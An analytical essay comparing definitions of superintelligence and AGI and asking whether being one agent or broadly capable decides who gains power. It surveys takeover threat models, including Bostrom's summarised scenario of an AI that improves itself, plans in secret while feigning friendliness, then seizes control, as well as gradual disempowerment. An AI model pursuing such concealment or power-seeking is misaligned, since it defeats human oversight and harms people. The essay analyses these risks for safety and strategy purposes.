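# Does It Matter Strategically Whether a Superintelligence Is a Single Agent or Generally Capable?

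## The question and the terms it turns on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that such an intellect would be very hard to control and might take over the world to reach its goals. People who haven't read the book tend to know the picture associated with it, of a single machine that pursues a goal and outperforms everyone at everything. The AI-risk researchers Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give a recent version in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, where they expect superintelligences to beat humanity about as easily as chess programs beat the world's best players.

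If this picture is right as it stands, the first such machine may permanently settle who holds power, and nobody may get the chance to correct a mistake in its design. But these strategic conclusions may depend on different parts of the picture. The engineer Eric Drexler objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that studies of the subject typically assume a mind inside a rational agent, an assumption that originated as an idealised model of human decision makers. In an earlier talk, EA Global's *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), he remarked that people who say "AGI" mean an AGI agent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or surpasses humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though several definitions compete.) Drexler still took the importance of agent-focused concerns for granted in his later retrospective, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs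 + 4 years*, and added that his own model anticipates a world where dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease.

### Three properties in one picture

The picture of superintelligence combines broad ability, agency, and being a single system. Ordinary software can already have any one of these without the other two.

A bot that bids in online auctions has agency, because it acts on its own toward an objective, but it lacks breadth, because it can only bid. It also lacks unity, because many such bots run at once for owners who are trying to outbid each other. A small language model has only breadth. It will attempt a recipe, a tax question or a sonnet, but it stops once it has responded, and the copies people run on separate laptops share no goal. The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses both examples in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* to illustrate the least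 worrying kinds of AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has only unity. It is a single system that does one thing, and the biologists who use it do all the acting.

Two of the properties can also occur together without the third. Every adult human is a general agent, but there are billions of them. In Drexler's example, a translation system could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering and still only translate text.

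Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, divides the concepts slightly differently, treating full AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. This separates how many things a system can do from how well it does them. The small language model is broad but weak, while AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is narrow but superhuman. "General capability" means breadth alone, so a claim about superintelligence needs both breadth and a very high level of skill.

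Aguirre's three properties leave open whether a superintelligence is one system or a million. When he tries to imagine superintelligence, though, he starts from a great many AGIs, each more capable than the top human experts, running at 100 times human speed, and able to coordinate extremely well. He thinks dealing with them would be more like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation than talking to a different mind.

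For strategic purposes, a system or set of systems is a single agent if its actions serve one coherent set of objectives, regardless of how many machines it runs on. A million copies of a program that all work toward the same end would count as one agent, while a single data centre hosting the software of rival firms would not. Independence of action, breadth and unity all come in degrees. Aguirre, for example, describes independence of action as a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents.

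### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

Bostrom has defined superintelligence in several ways, and the differences bear on the question. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect that far surpasses the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. In the third chapter of his 2014 book, he writes of intellects that far outdo today's best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019), a critic who quotes this line, explains that it specifies many domains to exclude ordinary computers, which have long outperformed people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

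The definition therefore requires breadth but not agency. None of these wordings refers to goals, plans or action in the world, so a system that only answered questions could meet the standard if its answers were good enough. Bostrom's fear of takeover also depends on premises about what such an intellect would be trying to do.

Bostrom's definitions are less consistent on whether a superintelligence can consist of many systems. The 1998 paper leaves the implementation open and allows "an ensemble of networked computers", but it excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom argued that these are not intellects and that they perform much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book does include groups, distinguishing speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence.

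A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a human brain copied into software, running at ten thousand times the biological rate. In a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s* collection, he says it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis claim is consistent with that rate, since four hours would give the emulation 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind.

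The quality form is harder to picture. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry, which follows the book, describes a system at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals, since chimpanzees would not work out algebra even with more time or in larger groups.

A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Adding members or organising them better can improve it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the chapter, describes the drawbacks of the collective form. The task has to split into parts that members can work on in parallel, the members have to spend effort communicating, and no single part gets done faster than one member can do it. For example, a person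 working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one.

People disagree about how much extra minds help. One commenter on the post claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The commenter did not post the data in the thread, so the exchange does little to settle the question. This disagreement would matter less if Bostrom is right that the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach. He argues that they are good at different tasks at first, but that any of them could eventually build the others.

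Bostrom's definition includes a collective form, so a superintelligence may be many minds. Including this form forces him to adjust the threshold, because a large company already performs feats that no individual can match. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of designing every part of a smartphone, and finds that corporations come closer to the collective form than to the speed or quality form. To exclude companies, Bostrom sets the threshold relative to the groups of the early twenty-first century, and grants that by the standards of the Pleistocene, present-day humanity is already approaching superintelligence. This is awkward for anyone who wants the word to mark a fixed point at which strategy changes. The collective form has to outperform today's organisations, which is a very different standard from the general definition's comparison with human minds.

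The definition of the collective form also leaves open how closely its members are integrated. In another passage reproduced on organism.earth, Bostrom asks whether the internet might become more than the backbone of "a loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and turn into something like a skull with a unified super-intellect inside. The loose and unified versions could be equally capable, but the definition doesn't settle whether they would be equally dangerous.

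### Agents, decisive leads and singletons

An agent uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A thermostat is not an agent, because it has a set temperature but makes no plans. A Go program is an agent in a limited way, because it plans with a model, but its world is a board of 361 points. In practice, Aguirre distinguishes passive systems, which supply information and leave the action to the user, from agents, which act themselves with more or less supervision. The Go program's goal of winning is also what its developers trained it for, while a chatbot gets its goal from the user for each task. Aguirre insists that AI systems can also develop goals that nobody gave them, and he calls the contrary view "absolute nonsense".

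A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition. The holder might be a machine, or a firm or government that can use one. It has the advantage whether or not it acts on it.

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives it two main powers: it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton is different from a single agent, though the terms are easy to confuse. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and a democratic world republic. He writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. He even counts a world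 without any central office, provided that all its advanced cultures have come to share fundamentally the same values. Conversely, a superintelligent machine can be a perfectly unified agent and still not be a singleton, because it has rivals that keep it from ruling.

A decisive lead is one route to a singleton, because the leader could use its technology to stop others from catching up. Bostrom also mentions slower routes, such as growing support for world government after a catastrophic war. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, though he calls this an open question.

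An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power, and multipolar if several actors of comparable power coexist. Neither is safe by definition. A multipolar world can fall into arms races that every party would prefer to avoid, and Bostrom's main argument for a good singleton is that it could end them. But a multipolar world has ways to limit the damage when one member goes wrong, none of which exist under a bad singleton. If a state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states can overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and those who stay can see a better example across the border.

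### Four outcomes as tests

Strategic implications are the consequences for who can gain power, whether others can check that power, whether mistakes can be corrected, and what policy should do. These are hard to test when stated so broadly, so it helps to ask about particular outcomes, four of which cover most of what people fear.

In a sudden takeover, AI seizes control against human wishes, too quickly for anyone to organise a response. The familiar picture fits this outcome best. Humans would not necessarily die, since a system that had taken control might have reasons to keep them alive or might not care either way.

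In gradual disempowerment, AI doesn't seize power. Companies and governments hand decisions to it because it is cheaper and better at making them, until people are no longer in control and cannot take the decisions back. Aguirre covers both this outcome and the previous one in a line about superhuman AI: "we will grant power to it, or it will take it". The difference matters for policy because a takeover has a moment when someone might notice and resist, while a slow transfer may consist entirely of steps that looked sensible to the people who took them.

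Extinction means that all humans die. It could follow a takeover, but it could also happen with nobody in charge. One danger Aguirre lists is that AI will spread the ability to create weapons of mass destruction and detach it from the social and legal systems that assign responsibility. That kind of catastrophe could happen even if no AI had ambitions of its own.

The last outcome is a concentration of power in the hands of people who command an obedient AI. Bostrom's 2005 note describes a state, an elite group or an individual that gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources. Alignment, the effort to make AI reliably do what humans want, does not remove this danger and could increase it, because an obedient system is more useful to a would-be dictator than an unreliable one. Aguirre argues more broadly that many of the risks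 would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

One outcome can lead to another, since a small group might seize power with the help of AI and later lose control of the AI. The outcomes still need separate treatment because they may depend on different properties. One claim, for example, is that the first laboratory to build a superintelligence will decide the future of the world. But the same total ability could instead be spread across a thousand specialised services owned by rival firms, held by one system that answers questions and never acts, or divided among a million agents, each with a different employer. In each case, the answer to whether a machine could still take over may differ from the answer to whether a president or a chief executive could.

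## What counts as strong or general AI

Claims about the first laboratory to build a superintelligence usually involve an earlier milestone, strong or general AI. People often mean different things by these terms, and can disagree about whether the milestone is decades away or already reached.

### Searle's "strong AI" and the later use

The older meaning of "strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer is a mind and literally understands things.

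Searle attacked this claim with a thought experiment. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching one set of symbols with another. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. He argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, so no program is enough by itself for understanding. Some critics replied that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

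Whether anything in the room understands the answers matters little for questions of power. In the thought experiment, the answers are assumed to be perfect, so a military commander who consulted the room would get the same advice either way.

Computer scientists later used the term "strong AI" without the claim about minds. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) complained that "strong" AI lacked a precise definition of intelligence, which they wanted in order to measure progress toward generally intelligent machines.

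"Artificial general intelligence" was about capability from the start. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The AI evaluation organisation METR notes that his definition came from work on international security. Hardly anyone noticed the term, and according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the researcher Shane Legg reinvented it a few years later for a book whose contributors had rejected "Real AI" as a title.

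### Definitions by paid work and by cognitive tasks

The best-known definition today comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" makes agency a requirement, so a system that only answered questions would not qualify, however good its answers were. "Outperform" is a higher bar than matching human performance. "Most" lets the system fail at nearly half of the work, and "economically valuable" excludes unpaid work.

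In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, quotes Wikipedia's definition of general AI as AI that "would match or surpass human capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks". Unlike OpenAI's definition, this one doesn't require the system to outperform people or act on its own, but it does require it to handle nearly every cognitive task. A system that only answered questions, but did so superbly, could arguably meet Wikipedia's definition without meeting OpenAI's. A fleet of machines that did 60% of the world's paid work better than people would meet OpenAI's definition, but it wouldn't meet Wikipedia's if it couldn't follow a novel or learn a new board game.

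Defining AGI by economic value has drawn several objections. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions for Google DeepMind in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They liked that OpenAI's definition is measurable, but pointed out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also worried that legal or social barriers might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, add that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. This counts against a threshold OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered that would define AGI as any AI able to generate $100 billion in profit.

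OpenAI has since become less specific. *Our principles*, by its chief executive (Altman, April 2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define the term.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, left human performance out of the definition altogether. Informally, they take intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Formally, the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

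Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent π is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ returns observations and rewards, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Almost any game or problem can be described this way, from guessing coin tosses to chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap total reward at 1, and E contains every environment that satisfies this cap and whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

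K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

This weighting gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score. Its V is high for chess, but chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of its past actions and the rewards that followed, because that program can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

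Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The weights also make Υ less useful for strategy. Human society is one very complicated environment and so carries little weight, which means that a system that was brilliant at business, war and politics but useless at everything else would score about as badly as Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that humans may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

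Their definition also assumes agency. They argue that intelligence without a goal would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. A chatbot seems to be a counterexample, since users act on its answers, although one can always describe a good answer as a reward.

### Levels of AGI and the ten-domain score

Morris and colleagues grade performance and generality separately. Their lowest level of AGI, Emerging, is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Competent, Expert and Exceptional AGI must reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and Superhuman AGI outperforms everyone. To qualify for a level, a system must meet its standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not required.

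On this scale, ChatGPT in 2023 was Emerging AGI, while AlphaFold was superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI most closely matches most earlier definitions, and that OpenAI's definition is closer to Exceptional AGI. They put autonomy on a separate scale because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool.

They did not settle which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system has to pass. A system's rating also depends on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English is judged against that of fluent writers. The protocol in Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* instead uses a demographically representative sample of adults. If few adults have a skill, a mediocre system could look poor by the first comparison and outstanding by the second.

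Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they specify ten domains to test, each worth 10 points. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

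According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), one advantage of this approach is that psychologists settled the domains in advance, so nobody can later declare success based only on the domains where a model does well. The definition excludes autonomous action and does not specify whether a model may rely on a person's prompts.

| Definition | What the system must do | Standard | Agency required? |
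|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Yes |
| Wikipedia | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Equal to humans or better | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Earn reward in all computable environments, with simple ones weighted most | A scale with no human mark | Assumed |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Median skilled adult | No |
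| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests in ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | No |

A single total score can hide a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 overall with zero for memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent.

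*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates GPT-5's total under stricter rules. The ordinary average in this version is 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 16%, and the harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive to low scores, is 0%. The 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handled GPT-5's zero for memory. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaced it with a floor of one in a million. A floor a thousand times smaller would have halved the result. If the memory score rose from 0 to 30%, the ordinary average would gain three points, while the geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

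### One ability profile, three verdicts

An invented system with five abilities shows how much the scoring rule affects whether an AI counts as strong or general. A score of 100 is the level of a skilled human, and the last column gives each ability's share of the value of all paid work.

| Ability | Score | Share of paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 160 | 5% |
| Writing and analysis | 120 | 35% |
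| Software | 140 | 10% |
| Learning on the job | 50 | 20% |
| Physical work | 30 | 30% |

The system's minimum score is 30, far below human level. Its average score is exactly 100, so by that measure it just qualifies as AGI. Its score weighted by economic value is 83, which is close to human level but still below it.

Small changes to the rules alter these verdicts. Hendrycks and colleagues give no extra credit for superhuman ability in a domain, and doing the same here by capping each score at 100 would lower the average to 76. OpenAI's definition depends on how much work the system does better than people, which here is exactly half by value and so isn't "most". Excluding physical work, as many definitions do, raises the weighted score to 106, and the system then outperforms people in 71% of the remaining work.

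The right rule depends on the question. The minimum suits a system that has to work without people, because nobody can make up for its weakest ability. Economic weights suit questions about jobs and wages. The plain average has little advantage beyond convenience, since no employer or army needs five abilities in equal amounts.

### Learning and competence

Learning on the job differs from the other entries in the profile because it is a way to acquire other abilities. Drexler objects that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse this ability to learn with existing competence. Those definitions go back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined a machine that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". That is a standard of adult competence, but people also call a child intelligent because she learns quickly. If a drug stopped an expert from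 forming new memories, nobody would deny his intelligence, because he could still produce brilliant solutions with the abilities he already had.

AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, which is hard to do in people. Each released version of a system can be fixed software that performs without learning, while developers pool the experience of many copies, train a better version and send it out as a download.

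Drexler cares about the distinction between learning and competence because it affects control. If competence required constant learning, a highly capable system would always be changing, and earlier safety test results might no longer apply to it. If the two are separable, developers can test a fixed version and keep the learning in a different process. In his view, general intelligence is the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a development process could have that ability even if none of its products did.

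His objection applies to some definitions of AGI more than others. OpenAI and Wikipedia define AGI by performance and don't mention how a system acquired it. Legg and Hutter, at the other extreme, treat the ability to solve a hard problem immediately as experience rather than intelligence. Morris and colleagues require both competence and the ability to learn. The ten-domain score also combines the two, so Drexler's expert could score at most 90 out of 100 after taking the drug.

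Keeping learning out of the product has a drawback, though. Cotra says AI agents still lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. She thinks this is why agents can beat experts on one-shot tasks but still do worse on long, open-ended projects. A company that wants to sell an agent able to hold down a job therefore has a reason to put the learning back in.

### How the definitions fare on the models of late 2026

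The strongest models of late 2026 prove famous open theorems and find new results in cryptography, but they are weaker at physical tasks. Their abilities are also uneven across non-physical tasks. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) collects scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The model got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It got only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures. 吴 concludes that the model approaches or passes human level where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, and often fails where procedures are long and goals are vague. The tests don't share a scale, so these percentages give only a rough picture of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

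Another weakness of the definitions is that none specifies a required success rate. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can work independently for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%. Whether the model "can do" a day's work therefore depends on the success rate chosen.

ARC-AGI-3 is the test closest in spirit to Legg and Hutter's idea. It puts a model in unfamiliar environments, where the model must work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with special software from OpenAI. 吴 explains that this software let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and carry forward a compressed record of what it had tried. Hendrycks and colleagues had already described such workarounds, in which a large working memory makes up for the lack of long-term storage, and warned that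 they can create an illusion of generality. But a company that buys the model can also buy the software, so the higher score may better indicate what the whole system can do.

The memory gap seems to remain. According to Huxiu, the model can invent its own notation in an unfamiliar environment more efficiently than the median human, but it doesn't retain the notation afterwards and can't build on it in the next task.

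On this evidence, there is a good case that GPT-6 Astra reaches the Competent level defined by Morris and colleagues, and its mathematics is far above that level, but nobody can confirm the rating without an agreed task list. The model probably falls short of 100 on the ten-domain score because of its weak memory. Its results on office work make it hard to argue that it meets the "virtually all cognitive tasks" standard. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) found no public evidence that the model outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's own definition requires, and settled on the label "Proto-AGI".

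### The dispute over whether AGI is already here

The same argument had come up earlier over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that it was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra replied in January 2026 that it met neither OpenAI's definition nor Wikipedia's, because it could not yet do some useful cognitive work that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine.

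A single failed job is weak evidence against a definition that requires only "most" work. Cotra's point about memory and learning on the job is a stronger objection to Ball's claim, because much paid work consists of long projects in which people learn as they go. But she did not think the term "AGI" was worth arguing about much, and wrote that it now "practically begs to be watered down". She prefers to forecast when a population of AI systems could keep itself going without humans.

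By September more prominent people were declaring that AGI had arrived. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. When a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler took to mean that it had become a marketing term. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Both men have products to sell. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

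Huxiu takes the continuing disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end the argument. But people who use different definitions could disagree about any system. Huxiu gives a better reason to doubt that AGI has arrived when it describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Cotra's vending machine failed in much the same way.

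What counts as AGI now matters less to OpenAI and Microsoft. Their agreement used to attach consequences to reaching AGI, but the two companies have replaced that trigger with a fixed term.

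## Whether outperforming humans across domains is enough for dominance, or necessary

Whatever label suits today's models, a superintelligence would by definition outperform people in virtually every domain. It is tempting to conclude from this alone that it would end up in charge. People rarely write the reasoning out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence outperforms humans in all domains.
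2. Strategy is a domain.
3. So a superintelligence outperforms humans at strategy.
4. The better strategist wins.
5. So a superintelligence wins.

The comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares draw with chess programs has the same shape, though they also give other reasons for their view.

### What the definition does and does not secure

The first three lines are hard to fault. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows for exceptions, but he doesn't make strategy one of them. In a passage that Drexler quotes, Bostrom writes that a full-blown superintelligence "would greatly excel at all of these tasks", which include strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation.

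But these lines would be just as true if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Someone could define a "superplane" as an aircraft that beats every other at speed, range, payload and price. By definition, a superplane would have a longer range than any existing bomber, but an air force couldn't tell from this whether anyone can build one. We would need to know about the technology to say whether a system with every ability at once is possible, and whether it would come before systems with only some of them.

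The claim that the better strategist wins is also ambiguous, because "better" can mean more skilled or more successful in actual conditions. If it means more skilled, the claim is often false, because skilled generals lose to larger armies. If it means more successful, the claim is true almost by definition, but nothing guarantees that a superintelligence is the better strategist. Bostrom's definition covers only cognitive performance, and success also depends on money, position, allies and luck. The argument works only if "better" means more skilled in line 3 and more successful in line 4.

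The gap between skill and dominance is hard to see in chess because both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who gave up his queen and both rooks would lose to an ordinary club player. A newly built AI system might start at a much greater disadvantage, since it would own nothing and run on somebody else's computers.

Skill can make up for a poor start if it lets the weaker side grow faster. Suppose a system begins with $1 million in resources, while its opponents hold $100 trillion between them and their resources grow by 3% a year. The system catches up after 49 years if its skill lets it grow by 50% a year, or after 27 months if it can double its resources every month. Faster growth also gives its opponents less time to react, because the system reaches 1% of their resources only seven months before catching up, compared with about 12 years at the slower rate. This model leaves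 out any attempt to stop the system, and nobody knows which growth rate is realistic. But it shows that whether greater skill is enough for dominance depends on how much growth that skill can produce, which we can't learn from a definition of superintelligence.

Whether outperforming humans is enough for dominance also depends on which humans the system outperforms. A system could beat every individual and still lose to an intelligence agency with 20,000 staff. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), grants that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, but replies that AI agents can also form groups and use technology, and that corporations are still limited by the abilities of the people in them. This narrows the gap between beating individuals and beating organisations but doesn't close it, because the organisations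 will have AI too. The relevant opponent is therefore a civilisation that uses the best AI systems it can get.

### Supercapabilities and superpowers

Drexler distinguishes supercapabilities, which are abilities that are enormous by present standards, from superpowers, which are abilities that exceed what the rest of the world can do at the time. He thinks superintelligence reliably brings supercapabilities, but brings superpowers only in a situation "that may or may not arise".

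In Bostrom's terminology, an agent has a "superpower" only if its capabilities in an area substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. He correctly infers that "at most one agent can possess a particular superpower at any given time". If two agents both had a hacking superpower, each would have to be better at hacking than the rest of civilisation, including the other agent, which is a contradiction.

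For example, a system that can find every serious flaw in the world's software has a hacking superpower if nobody else has anything similar, because it can enter almost any computer. If the software's makers got an equally good system a year earlier and repaired the flaws, the same system would be just as skilled but would find little to attack.

Drexler accepts that using AI to speed up AI research could put one system or laboratory far ahead of its nearest rival, and that strong abilities that its rivals lack could then give it a decisive strategic advantage. But he argues that this outcome depends on the path of development and on choices people make along the way, so a forecast of dominance has to argue that the leader would get that far ahead as well as that it would have the abilities.

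Drexler also describes a prepared world in which superintelligent agents with hostile goals could exist without taking over. Defenders would use AI at that level to invent attacks and test protections against them, then install protections with a wide margin of safety and watch for physical threats. He notes that some practical operating systems already have mathematical proofs of their security. However, such a proof covers only the properties it states, and an attacker could still target the hardware or the staff. Drexler calls his idea an abstract sketch and admits that it raises hard questions about law and enforcement. The plan also requires defenders to have very strong AI before a dangerous agent does, and to spend heavily on protection before anything has gone wrong.

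Bostrom's account of a takeover depends on more than the definition of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter of his book, summarises the account in stages. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It gains whatever superpowers it still lacks, plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and only then acts openly. The self-improvement stage is meant to give the AI its lead over everyone else. If that stage is slow, or if several systems go through it together, the later stages change.

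### How much power extra intelligence brings

A lead in intelligence also has to turn into power. To show that it can, Bostrom points to humans, who gained control of the planet with mental faculties slightly better than those of other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a man does to a mouse. Davis asks what happens if it is instead "like the relation of an elephant to a mouse", where the elephant is far more intelligent but doesn't rule over mice.

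The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to the review in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It complained that Davis attributed claims to Bostrom that are stronger than Bostrom's own, including that intelligence can be infinite and that a superintelligence would reach "virtual omnipotence". The correction is fair, but it doesn't answer Davis's objection. Bostrom's argument only needs greater intelligence to bring enough power to overcome opposition, and Davis doubts that even a big increase in intelligence must do that.

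Carlsmith, who is much more worried about AI than Davis, makes a similar concession. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This suggests that much of our power comes from knowledge people accumulated and passed on. Commenters on the reading-group post made the same point, noting that human capabilities grew enormously over the last 20,000 years while human brains hardly changed. One commenter replied that people in the Stone Age had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did.

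The role of culture weakens the claim that raw intelligence brought humans to power. But an AI model doesn't have to start from nothing as a Stone Age child would, because its training data contains much of what people have written down. It could start with that accumulated knowledge and add greater intelligence to it.

A second doubt is whether greater intelligence helps much with long-term strategy. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that processing more information helps a great deal with short and medium-length tasks, but they expect diminishing returns for long-term planning because the future is too hard to predict. If they are right, a deceptive, power-seeking AI would be one more such actor among the many that already exist, and its human opponents could use AI for all the shorter tasks where AI does help.

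Their evidence is that people with exceptional intelligence don't dominate the jobs where long-term planning matters most. They cite figures in which chief executives score only about one standard deviation above average on intelligence tests, a level roughly one person in six exceeds. If test scores alone decided who ran America's hundred largest companies, their chief executives would score about five standard deviations above average.

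One reply is that companies may choose their leaders for qualities other than intelligence, or choose badly, so the figures don't measure what extra intelligence would do in the job. Another is that income seems to keep rising with test scores, even among people with very high ones. A more basic reply is that all humans may be close together on the full scale of possible planning ability. If so, luck and connections would decide most contests between people, but a system far outside the human range could still have a large advantage. Barak and Edelman accept that they can't rule this out, but they see no evidence for it. Data about people couldn't provide that evidence, because nobody in the data is outside the human range.

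Strategy may also be a smaller part of success than people assume. Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and decision analysis, estimates that most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on it. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), he guesses that improving an organisation's overall strategy by 20% might add only 0.5% to its profit growth. Many organisations do well because they have a monopoly or get a long list of details right, and when they make bad decisions, someone inside had often recommended the right one. Gooen still expects AI to match the best human strategists fairly soon. His numbers are guesses about organisations that obey the law and already have a reasonable plan, so they may not apply to an agent willing to steal or start a war.

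### Tests in which models run businesses

Running a business combines planning, negotiation and competition, and researchers can test models on it repeatedly. The results show how well high general ability turns into success when other people have their own interests, but not what a superintelligence would achieve, because none of the models tested is one.

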